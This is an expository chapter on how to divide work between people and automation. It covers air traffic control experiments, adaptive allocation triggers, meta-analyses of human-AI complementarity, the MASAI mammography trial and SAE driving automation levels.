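Both sides should agree in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, so that a finding of no effect could count as evidence. Wickens and colleagues would expect controllers to catch fewer failures as the degree of automation rises, with the largest drop between the version that shows a conflict and the one that recommends a turn. Jamieson and Skraaning would expect no consistent drop. If controllers with more automation missed the false altitude more often but coped as well as the others when the software stopped, the lumberjack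 effect would hold only for failures that people must notice for themselves.

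## Who should decide the division of work while it is going on

The experiments on failures mostly compared divisions of work that stayed fixed throughout a session, but the work itself usually changes. An air traffic controller who needs no help at six in the morning may be overloaded by eight, so a division that works well at first may work badly two hours later. A person or a program has to decide when to change the division.

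### Four ways to decide

Suppose a program can resolve simple conflicts between aircraft. There are four ways to decide which conflicts it gets:

| Who decides | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The program always takes certain kinds of conflict | The division can't respond to the situation |
| The machine | The program takes conflicts when it estimates that the controller is overloaded | The estimate may be wrong, and the controller can't correct it |
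| The person | The controller hands over conflicts one at a time | Handing over takes effort when the controller has least to spare |
| The machine, with a human veto | The program assigns the conflicts, and a person can change the assignment | The person has to notice a bad assignment in time |

Allocating work is a decision, so Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation apply to it too. When a program allocates conflicts and the controller can veto its choices, the allocation is at about level 6. Without a veto, the allocation is at level 7 or above, even if the program assigns every conflict to the controller.

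Researchers at the University of Valenciennes tried the last three options with air traffic controllers in a programme that ran from about 1990 into the 2000s. The French air navigation research centre supported the work.

### Letting the machine allocate

*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes their first simulator, SPECTRA V1. A program called SAINTEX detected conflicts by extending each aircraft's path into the future. It could resolve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one of them and later sending it back to its route.

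The controller's screen showed these simple conflicts in a special colour, with SAINTEX's proposed turn and the latest time it could act. In the explicit mode, the controller decided which conflicts to hand over and could take them back. In the implicit mode, the computer estimated how demanding the traffic was. When the estimate passed a limit, it gave SAINTEX the simple conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not reverse this.

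Nine qualified controllers each handled 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, with about 20 conflicts. Eight of the nine found the work hardest without help. Comparing the two assisted modes, four reported a lower workload when the machine allocated the conflicts and four when they allocated them themselves.

Millot and Vanderhaegen give results for 15 controllers, six of them inexperienced. The figures cover only the conflicts that the controllers kept.

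| | No help | Controller allocates | Machine allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of conflicts detected | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Share of detected conflicts handled correctly | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Share both detected and handled correctly | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

The controllers noticed conflicts equally often in both modes, so the advantage of the implicit mode came entirely from what they did afterwards. One likely reason is that they no longer had to manage the allocation. Lemoine and colleagues point out that in the explicit mode the controller had to resolve conflicts and also predict which ones to give away.

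Practice is another possible reason for the improvement from 0.85 to 0.92, because the experimenters did not balance the order of the sessions. Controllers first worked without help, then allocated conflicts themselves, and finally let the machine allocate them. The traffic was different each time, but by the last session the controllers knew the simulator better. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement is due to the machine's allocation.

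The controllers disliked the implicit mode anyway, because they could not take a conflict back when they thought SAINTEX had a poor solution. In the explicit mode, a controller might start on a simple conflict while traffic was light, then meet a difficult one that SAINTEX could not handle. By then it was often too late to hand over the simple one.

### Adding a second controller and a veto

French controllers normally work in pairs. A radar controller talks to the pilots and resolves conflicts, while a planning controller looks further ahead, coordinates with neighbouring sectors and tries to keep the radar controller's workload reasonable. SPECTRA V2 gave the job of allocating work to the planning controller, who was already doing something similar.

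The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, the pair had no help. In the second, the planning controller chose which conflicts to give to SAINTEX. In the third, a scheduling program called PLAF predicted when the radar controller would be overloaded and assigned conflicts accordingly, but the planning controller could change the assignments. PLAF's display covered the next 30 minutes, so PLAF could move work before the overload began.

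Three pairs of controllers from the centre at Reims took part, each with about 60 aircraft an hour. This time the researchers varied the order of the arrangements. Lemoine Pacaux (1998), in *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes*, the thesis of the researcher who later published as Pacaux-Lemoine, counted how often aircraft came closer together than the rules allow:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
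|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Planning controller allocates | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| PLAF allocates, with a veto | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The arrangement with a veto had the fewest errors, but three pairs are too few to establish that it is the safest. If two arrangements were equally safe and errors occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 would happen by chance more than half the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about 10% of the time. The case for having some help is therefore stronger than the case for preferring the veto to the planning controller's own choices. Fuel use and flight times differed little.

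The controllers accepted this division of roles. All the radar controllers preferred to have the planning controller allocate the conflicts, because the planning controller had more information, and earlier. But the simulator left out radio calls and coordination with neighbouring sectors, which made the planning controller's job unusually light. It is uncertain whether a real planning controller would have time to check PLAF's assignments.

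There were also some signs of complacency. Only one radar controller in three took the time to look at PLAF's display, which explained the assignments. When the planning controller made the allocation, about 56% of the orders to aircraft were changes of heading, compared with 45% in the other two arrangements. A change of heading keeps an aircraft at its altitude, where it is less likely to get in the way of aircraft that SAINTEX is managing at other altitudes. Lemoine Pacaux suggested that radar controllers used more heading changes because they were following SAINTEX's actions more closely. If so, they followed its actions less closely when PLAF made the allocation. However, the radar controllers handed over about a third of the traffic and said they kept checking what SAINTEX did with it.

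### A problem with three aircraft

A veto did not help when SAINTEX treated two aircraft as a separate conflict but the controller saw them as part of a larger problem.

Take three aircraft, A, B and C, at the same altitude, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. A is flying east. B is flying north and will reach the point where its path crosses A's at the same moment as A. C is also flying east, 10 miles due north of A. The rules require 6 miles between aircraft, so only A and B are in conflict.

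Five minutes before the crossing, someone has to turn one of them. A 15-degree turn by A would separate it from B in either direction, but the direction matters for C. The table gives the smallest distance between each pair, in nautical miles:

| Plan | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody turns | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |
| A turns left and passes in front of B | 7.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| A turns right and passes behind B | 7.4 | 10 | 7.1 |

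A program that looks only at the two aircraft in conflict could turn A either left or right. If it turns A left, the controller has to move C out of the way, which is more work than turning A right. The controller also has to study all three aircraft before knowing whether it is safe to hand over two of them. By then most of the thinking is done, so there is little to gain from handing them over.

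Even a program that checked for C could group the aircraft wrongly, because which aircraft belong together depends on what the controller intends to do, and the positions on the radar don't show this. If the controller is about to send C down to another altitude, for example, C is no longer part of the problem and A can turn left.

### Handing over the calculation

The Valenciennes group's next system, AMANDA, let the controllers define the problem. In *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) call this task delegation, in which the software carries out the work using a strategy that a person has chosen. SAINTEX had always used its own strategy.

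The researchers first studied how controllers cooperate without such software. They had six teams of three controllers from Bordeaux share the same traffic and classified what they said to each other. Controllers volunteered information in 58% of the classified exchanges and asked for it in 15%. When their views of the situation clashed, one controller imposed a solution in 58% of cases and gave way in 19%. They negotiated in only 23%, and about three-quarters of those negotiations were about strategy.

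Controllers negotiate by giving short explanations that rely on shared experience. Debernard and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to build software that could do the same, which is a good reason to leave strategy to people. The software could more easily work out the details once the controllers had agreed on a plan.

AMANDA V2 had two main parts: a program called STAR and a common work space, which displayed the common frame of reference on a screen that both controllers and STAR could add to. Solving a conflict went as follows:

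1. A controller groups the aircraft that belong to the problem into a "cluster".
2. A controller enters a directive, such as "turn A behind B", without giving an angle or a time.
3. STAR calculates possible paths and selects one, taking into account safety, the number of instructions and the size of the detour.
4. If the new path would bring the aircraft too close to another one, STAR adds that aircraft to the cluster as a warning.
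5. A controller accepts the solution, changes it or rejects it, and can let STAR send the instructions to the aircraft.

In the three-aircraft example, the controller would put A, B and C in one cluster and enter "turn A behind B". STAR would calculate that A should turn 15 degrees to the right five minutes before the crossing. If the controller overlooked C and told A to pass in front of B, STAR would add C to the cluster. If the controller already had a plan for C, they could tell STAR to ignore C. The software no longer has to infer the plan, and it can still point out something the controller missed.

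### Testing AMANDA

Six professional controllers tested AMANDA V2 in three pairs, over two days each. The traffic was twice as heavy as usual, with 36 to 42 aircraft in 45 minutes. Each pair worked in three situations:

- **Situation A:** STAR was disconnected, and the controllers had only the common work space.
- **Situation B:** the planning controller created the clusters and chose the strategies, and the radar controller decided whether to delegate the solutions to STAR.
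- **Situation C:** the planning controller created the clusters, and the radar controller both chose the strategies and decided what to delegate.

Situation B seemed to work best. The planning controller was busier than in situation A, while the radar controller did about the same amount of work. The radar controller sent fewer instructions to aircraft but spent more time on the shared display. In situation C, the radar controller had more to do than without STAR. Controllers reported a significantly higher workload in C than in A, and their reported workload in B did not differ significantly from either. As in SPECTRA, the help was most useful when the radar controller did not have to organise it.

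The controllers created a cluster in the common work space for 93% of conflicts, but they used STAR more selectively. In situations B and C, they delegated at least part of the solution to it in about 47% of clusters and all of it in about 11%. They often let STAR make the first turn and then sent the aircraft back to its route themselves, because STAR waited until the two aircraft were 12 miles apart, twice the required distance. This delay probably also explains why flights used 1% to 2% less fuel with STAR off in most of the comparisons.

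In situation B, controllers were no longer reluctant to delegate problems with three aircraft. They delegated the solution completely for 45% of these problems, compared with 30% of problems with two aircraft. The difference may not be reliable with so few controllers, but it suggests that they were more willing to delegate the rest of the work when they had defined the problem themselves.

Guiost, Debernard and colleagues report in *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control supported by a Meta-Common Workspace* that the automatic conflict alert never went off, despite the doubled traffic. That is reassuring, but it is not evidence that STAR made the traffic safer, because the alert didn't go off in the sessions without STAR either. The experiment also can't show how much the common work space itself helped, because none of the three situations reproduced the controllers'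 ordinary equipment.

The controllers found the interface awkward, mainly because entering a strategy took too many steps. Time spent on entry reduces the time that delegation saves. If a conflict takes 90 seconds to resolve by hand, and the controller needs 40 seconds to enter the strategy and 30 to check the result, delegating saves only 20 seconds. Cutting the entry time to 20 seconds would double the saving, even if STAR calculated turns no better than before.

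Debernard and colleagues concluded that they needed a larger experiment and a better interface. Guiost and colleagues also wanted to extend the common work space to neighbouring sectors, so that controllers would know what their counterparts there planned to do with an aircraft before it arrived.

### When the machine should step in

SPECTRA's implicit mode is an example of adaptive allocation, in which the machine changes the division of work. Any such system needs a trigger, the sign that makes it take on work or give it back. There are four main kinds:

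| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | The software estimates demand from the number of aircraft and conflicts | The same traffic may be easy for one controller and hard for another |
| Performance | The software steps in after the controller misses a conflict | Help arrives only once something has gone wrong |
| Event | The software takes over when two aircraft are about to collide | The designer must have foreseen the event |
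| Physiological signal | The software detects strain from changes in the controller's heartbeat | The signal may change for other reasons |

Even an accurate trigger can produce many unnecessary changes if overload is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of the time that the controller is overloaded, $s$ the probability that the system detects an overload, and $q$ the probability that it reports one by mistake when there is none. The probability that a report is correct is then

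$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+q(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a controller is overloaded 5% of the time, and a heart monitor detects 90% of these overloads but also gives a false alarm 10% of the time when the controller is coping. Only about 32% of its alarms would be correct, so if each alarm changed the division of work, about two in three changes would interrupt someone who was doing fine.

Some systems therefore wait for two signs, such as a high workload and a drop in performance. If the second sign is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 81% of the reports are correct, but the system misses 19% of overloads instead of 10%. In practice the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

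Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments that compared a changing division of work with a fixed one or with manual work. The results are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favour the changing division:

| Measure | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
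| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

These figures are rounded, and the benefits are modest to moderate. The benefits may not have come from changing the division at the right moment, because some of the comparisons were with people who had no automation at all. A stricter test would give another group the same amount of automation at times unrelated to their needs. If that group did just as well, matching the timing to people's needs would have made no difference.

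Triggers based on the operator's state, such as workload, had the largest effects, followed by triggers based on events. Those based on performance had the smallest and least consistent effects. An operator who makes a small mistake may be about to correct it, and may feel reprimanded if the machine immediately takes over. Jessica Johnson also found that people trusted these systems more when the systems showed who was in control and why control had changed.

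The trigger also has to lead to the right kind of help. A robot operator overloaded by watching video for threats may gain little from software that takes over the steering.

### When the person should decide

Some of the same experiments let people change the division themselves. In work by Sauer and colleagues that Jessica Johnson describes, people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they controlled the level of automation than when the machine did. Changes of level triggered by their performance sometimes increased their workload, fatigue and anxiety. In a less stressful experiment, neither way of changing the level clearly improved performance on the main task.

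Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed a form of delegation called a playbook, named after the plays a sports team rehearses. A coach can call a play in a few words because the players already know their parts and can adapt to what the opponents do. In a playbook for drones, the operator might call "search this area" and leave everything else to the software. The operator could also add details, such as which drones to use or a road to avoid, and the software would plan the rest within those limits.

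This is close to what AMANDA's directives did for a single conflict, but a playbook lets the person choose how much to specify each time. They can plan the whole search if they have a quiet hour, or call the play and correct it later if they have only ten seconds.

In tests published in 2005, Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues studied a simple playbook by having people direct teams of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The participants did better when they could both call plays and steer individual robots than when they could do only one, although their workload rose slightly. Choosing how to delegate also takes effort, so a flexible playbook may help less when the operator is very busy.

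### Software that sets its own level

A machine that changes its own level of automation is hard to test because its behaviour and the person's depend on each other. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, propose examining this interaction before anyone builds the system. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, such as cars that share control with their drivers.

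The method starts with a computer simulation of how a driver perceives, thinks and acts. An algorithm uses the simulated driver's behaviour to build a much simpler model, with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The method then treats driving as a game between the car and the driver. The car wins if it avoids every unsafe state, and software searches for a strategy that wins no matter which of the modelled actions the driver takes.

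If there is no such strategy, the car may need to know more about the driver, such as whether the driver is looking at the road, or it may need another action, such as emergency braking. Each level of automation is a different set of actions that the car may use, so the designer can look for the lowest level at which the car can guarantee safety.

The guarantee covers only the simplified driver model, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues also test the strategy on the full simulation. They propose refining the simple model if the strategy fails there, but had not yet done so in their example, a simplified driving scenario without human participants. A real driver might do something that neither model includes, such as braking hard when startled by the car's intervention. The method is a promising way to find design faults early, but designs still need to be tested with real drivers.

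AI agents also set their own level of automation when they choose between acting and asking for permission. If an agent earned autonomy gradually, as Team Agent's users wanted, people would control how its autonomy changed over the long term, even if the agent still decided whether to ask for each request. The users' preference is not evidence that this arrangement works best.

### Matching the decision to the work

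Who should decide depends mostly on how much time there is and who has the relevant information. A fixed division is suitable when the work is predictable or when there is no time to decide who does what. There is a good case for letting the machine change the division when a clear event leaves the person unable to act in time, as with emergency braking. Outside emergencies, the evidence that changes made by the machine help with workload is encouraging, but the evidence that they improve safety is weaker, and the results depend heavily on what triggers the change.

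When the right division depends on people's plans, as in the three-aircraft problem, people should decide it. AMANDA's results suggest that the busiest person should not be the one who decides. When nobody has time to allocate every piece of work, a reasonable compromise is for the machine to propose a division that a person can veto. This arrangement had the fewest errors in SPECTRA V2, but that result comes from three pairs of controllers, and an overloaded person may let a bad proposal through.

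The French experiments did not compare SPECTRA's veto directly with AMANDA's delegation, so it is unclear which is better under the same traffic. The long-term effects are even less certain, because none of the experiments in Jessica Johnson's review measured whether people kept their skills over a long period. Only two tested how people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

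Delegation in advance is also worth testing. During a quiet period, a planning controller could tell the software to take any conflict between two aircraft in the northern half of the sector once there are more than 15 aircraft, except those bound for one particular airport. The software would then take over these conflicts at the busy moment, but under a rule the controller chose when there was time to think.

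## Whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two

When a machine can do a whole task, such as making a diagnosis, people have to ask whether it is worth keeping a person involved. This question didn't arise with SAINTEX and STAR because they could do only part of an air traffic controller's job.

A person and a machine show complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. This is a stronger claim than augmentation, which means only that the person does better with the machine's help than without it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, shows the difference. Clinicians who used ordinary reference material scored 75% on diagnostic problems. Those who worked with a language model scored 85% if the model gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first. The model alone scored 90%. Its help improved the clinicians' scores,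 but there was no sign of complementarity. The gap between the pairs and the model alone was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that the clinicians made the model's answers worse either.

### When checking the machine's work pays

In a common arrangement, the machine produces an answer and a person reviews it. Suppose the machine is right with probability $p$. The reviewer wrongly overrides a share $w$ of its correct outputs and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. The accuracy after review is then

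$$p(1-w)+(1-p)c = p + c(1-p) - wp$$

Review therefore raises accuracy only if

$$c(1-p) > wp$$

If a machine is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who spoils 5% of its right outputs ($w=0.05$) and corrects 30% of its wrong ones ($c=0.30$) lowers accuracy to 88.5%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls even though the reviewer is six times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. With the same $w$, the review helps only if $c$ exceeds 0.45.

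If the machine is right 99% of the time and $w$ is 0.05, $c$ would have to exceed 4.95 for the reviewer to improve accuracy, which is impossible because $c$ cannot exceed 1. Even a reviewer who corrected every error would lower accuracy to about 95%. With $c=0.30$, the reviewer could wrongly override no more than about 0.3% of the correct outputs without lowering accuracy. In general, the reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to correct a wrong output as to wrongly override a right one. That ratio is 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%.

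The machine also affects $w$ and $c$. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. In another experiment, recruiters read applications less carefully with a better AI than with a deliberately imperfect one. A more accurate machine may therefore lower $c$, much as reliable automation may leave operators less ready for a failure. It may also lower $w$, because people override a machine less when they trust it. The net effect is hard to predict without measuring both.

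### A hundred experiments, then four hundred papers

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, such as classifying an image. It did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, than on decision tasks. This may be because a decision often forces people to choose between their own answer and the machine's, while a writer can keep the best parts of both drafts.

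Most of those experiments used older AI that classified things. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, updated the analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. They combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, the combination did worse by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

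So the pattern still holds with generative AI. The gain over people working alone was largest where the AI was better than the person, mostly in decision tasks. This is consistent with the 2024 finding that combinations do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger. A person who follows a stronger AI's advice most of the time will improve a lot but still do worse than the AI.

The averages hide large differences between experiments, and only a minority of the papers tested the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because in a small experiment whichever of the person or the machine scores higher has probably had some luck. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of the agents' work themselves and call for larger independent checks.

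### Errors that people could have caught

Complementarity requires people to be right on some of the cases where the machine is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using questions on factual knowledge, long texts and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of people recruited online got 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Choosing between the two answers based on how confident each party was raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

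The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came on questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, people's accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not significant.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for a combination of people and a machine to improve on either alone. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as recognising a lie or a dangerous plan by an AI agent. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's model Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed would have scored 78.0%.

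Help from the AI reduced this opportunity. When people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with short reasons, the share of Sonnet's errors on which they were right fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. They also contradicted fewer of its correct answers, about 16% instead of 24%. At that rate, the review condition requires them to be right on about 31% of the errors, so the assisted groups scored 61.7%, below Sonnet alone. A second method, in which Google's Gemini split each question into parts and people checked or completed them, scored 64.5%. That is about one percentage point above Gemini alone, too little to be good evidence of complementarity.

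Software also could not reliably pick the better answer afterwards. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, people and confidence measures. Even when they chose the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the better single source. This is a practical obstacle to learning to defer, which works only if the system can tell which cases to pass to a person.

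People can also trust a machine too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with help from a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. By the formula above, they must have overridden at least 15% of the model's correct judgements, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

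Experts have also had trouble benefiting from a machine's help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

A person and a machine together sometimes do beat the better of the two. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant does not respond. The AI checked every legal requirement better than unassisted reviewers did. Reviewers who used it still caught most of its mistakes, and they did better than the AI alone on most requirements. This may be because a reviewer can look up a specific requirement in the case file, whereas someone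 judging whether a stranger is lying has nothing to check.

Most participants in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues were not experts, and both research teams chose tasks on which the models made many mistakes. Experts might catch more errors, but as models improve, they leave fewer to catch, and the review condition becomes harder to meet.

### Counting the same evidence twice

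One explanation for why people with good advice do worse than the adviser is correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of information as independent when they partly rest on the same evidence. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray and suspects a tumour, and a program that has analysed the same X-ray also reports one. If the doctor treats the program's report as independent evidence, he or she counts the shadow twice.

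Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out the consequences mathematically. A person and a machine estimate an unknown quantity, each from a set of clues. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The amount of information is measured as precision, the inverse of the variance: $t$ for what everyone knows beforehand, $h$ for the person's clues and $a$ for the machine's. The average squared errors are

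$$\text{person alone: }\frac{1}{t+h}\qquad \text{machine alone: }\frac{1}{t+a}$$

$$\text{together: }\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda a}{T^2},\quad\text{where } T=t+h+a$$

The term $1/T$ would be the whole error if the clues really were independent. The other term is the penalty for the overlap. Rearranging these expressions shows that the machine alone beats the pair when

$$2\lambda a(t+a) > h(t+h+a)$$

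Suppose that $t=h=1$ and the person already knows half of the machine's clues. The threshold is then $a=\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The table gives the errors for three machines.

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Together, with double counting | Together, combined perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.429 |
| 1.8 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.388 | 0.355 |

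In the meta-analyses, the strongest machines help people most, but the pair does worse than the machine alone. A person who combined the information perfectly would still do slightly better than the machine.

More overlap makes matters worse. If the overlap exceeds one half, a weak machine makes the person less accurate than they were alone. Above a higher limit, 0.75 in this example, the pair is never the best choice, however good the machine is.

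Amin and colleagues conclude that as machines improve, the machine alone will eventually do best unless people learn to use its advice better. That also depends on the machine having enough of the evidence. A program that has no record of what a patient said in the consulting room may not reach that point.

No one has tested the model against people's actual decisions, and it assumes people know how accurate the machine is. Participants in the deception experiment made a different mistake by giving an accurate machine too little weight. The model's most useful implication is that designers should build AI that looks for what people miss. A display could also separate new evidence from evidence the person has already seen.

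### Dividing the work in breast screening

In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments were not designed to test this, so other differences between the experiments might explain the result. But such a division worked well in MASAI, a large Swedish trial.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the MASAI trial changed this for half of the women. Software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists looked at these marks after first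 reading the images without them. Radiologists decided whom to call back for more tests.

The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

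| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI method found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Interval cancers fell by 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not show that the method reduces interval cancers.

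Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening might have found some of the other extra cancers at the next visit. Some may never have caused harm, particularly among cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 68 of these and the other group had 45. Later screening rounds should help show how much of the extra detection benefits patients.

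MASAI does not show whether radiologists and AI together beat the better of the two, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. In another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, AI alone did about as well as two radiologists, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. MASAI also cannot separate the benefit of the AI's risk scores from that of its marks.

Dividing the work saved so much effort because radiologists found very few cancers in the many examinations with low scores. In Lång and colleagues' earlier analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000, compared with 208 among the 2,875 with a score of 10. In Spain, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let software exclude low-risk examinations from radiologists' reading to test whether anyone needs to read them. According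 to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the study of 31,301 women found more cancers with less work.

### What a reviewer is still for

Accuracy alone gives little reason to have someone check every output of a very accurate machine. Consider a reviewer who corrects 30% of the machine's errors ($c=0.30$) and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs ($w=0.05$). If the machine is right 99% of the time, this reviewer corrects three errors per 1,000 outputs and introduces about 50. If the software instead sends the reviewer only 50 doubtful outputs, which include eight of the ten errors, the reviewer corrects 2.4 errors and introduces 2.1 on average, which is about even. If the extra time per case raises $c$ to 0.60, the reviewer corrects 4.8 errors.

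This works only if the software can recognise doubtful cases. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. An employer who keeps a reviewer for accuracy should therefore measure $w$ and $c$ on real cases, including some on which the machine is confidently wrong.

A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if some errors are much more costly than others. Let $M$ be the cost of letting a wrong output through and $K$ the cost of overriding a right one. Review then reduces the expected cost, before paying the reviewer, if

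$$c(1-p)M > wpK$$

At 99% accuracy, with the same $w$ and $c$, this is true when $M$ is more than 16.5 times $K$. Delaying a safe change to a hospital's software for an hour may do little harm compared with letting through one that would delete patient records.

People may also have information the machine lacks. In the early MASAI analysis, radiologists called back 114 women with scores of 1 to 9 because the women had reported symptoms such as a lump. Two models are also more likely to make the same mistakes than a person and a model are. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. A person who judges a random sample of cases without seeing the machine's answers can find faults that a second model would share, without making any correct outputs wrong.

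Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. Lång and colleagues left the final decision to radiologists partly because the law on AI reading mammograms without a radiologist was uncertain. A hospital may also want a doctor who can explain a decision to a patient and answer for it. But a doctor who cannot in practice disagree with the machine would be in the double bind that Woods described.

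## Level scales in rules and in AI agents

A rule that keeps a person responsible for a machine's work has to specify what that person must do and when. Regulators, standards bodies and AI researchers often use levels for this. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels described designs, but the newer scales also have to make clear to drivers, companies and courts who must do what. A useful level would therefore specify who acts, who monitors, and who takes over when the machine can't continue (the fallback).

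### Driving

The usual scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. In the version of April 2021 it has six levels:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car, in some conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
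| 4 | Car, in some conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

Lorente and colleagues group levels 1 and 2 as assisted driving and levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most, although the car may move in exactly the same way at both levels. If a lorry has stopped in the lane ahead, a driver at level 2 has to notice it and brake if the car doesn't. At level 3, the car has to detect the lorry, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

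At Level 3, then, the car does the monitoring and the driver remains the fallback, but the driver may have lost track of the traffic. Bainbridge warned about this kind of sudden handover. Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, drivers normally have at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in that time. Drivers can take over in time for the end of a motorway, but not when a load falls off a lorry 100 metres ahead, so the car must handle such emergencies itself.

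A driving feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well it drives. A feature that could take a car across a city unaided is still level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who watches the road. The level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, which avoids some of the trouble airlines had when they gave an entire aircraft one level. Emergency braking doesn't raise the level, because it acts only for a moment.

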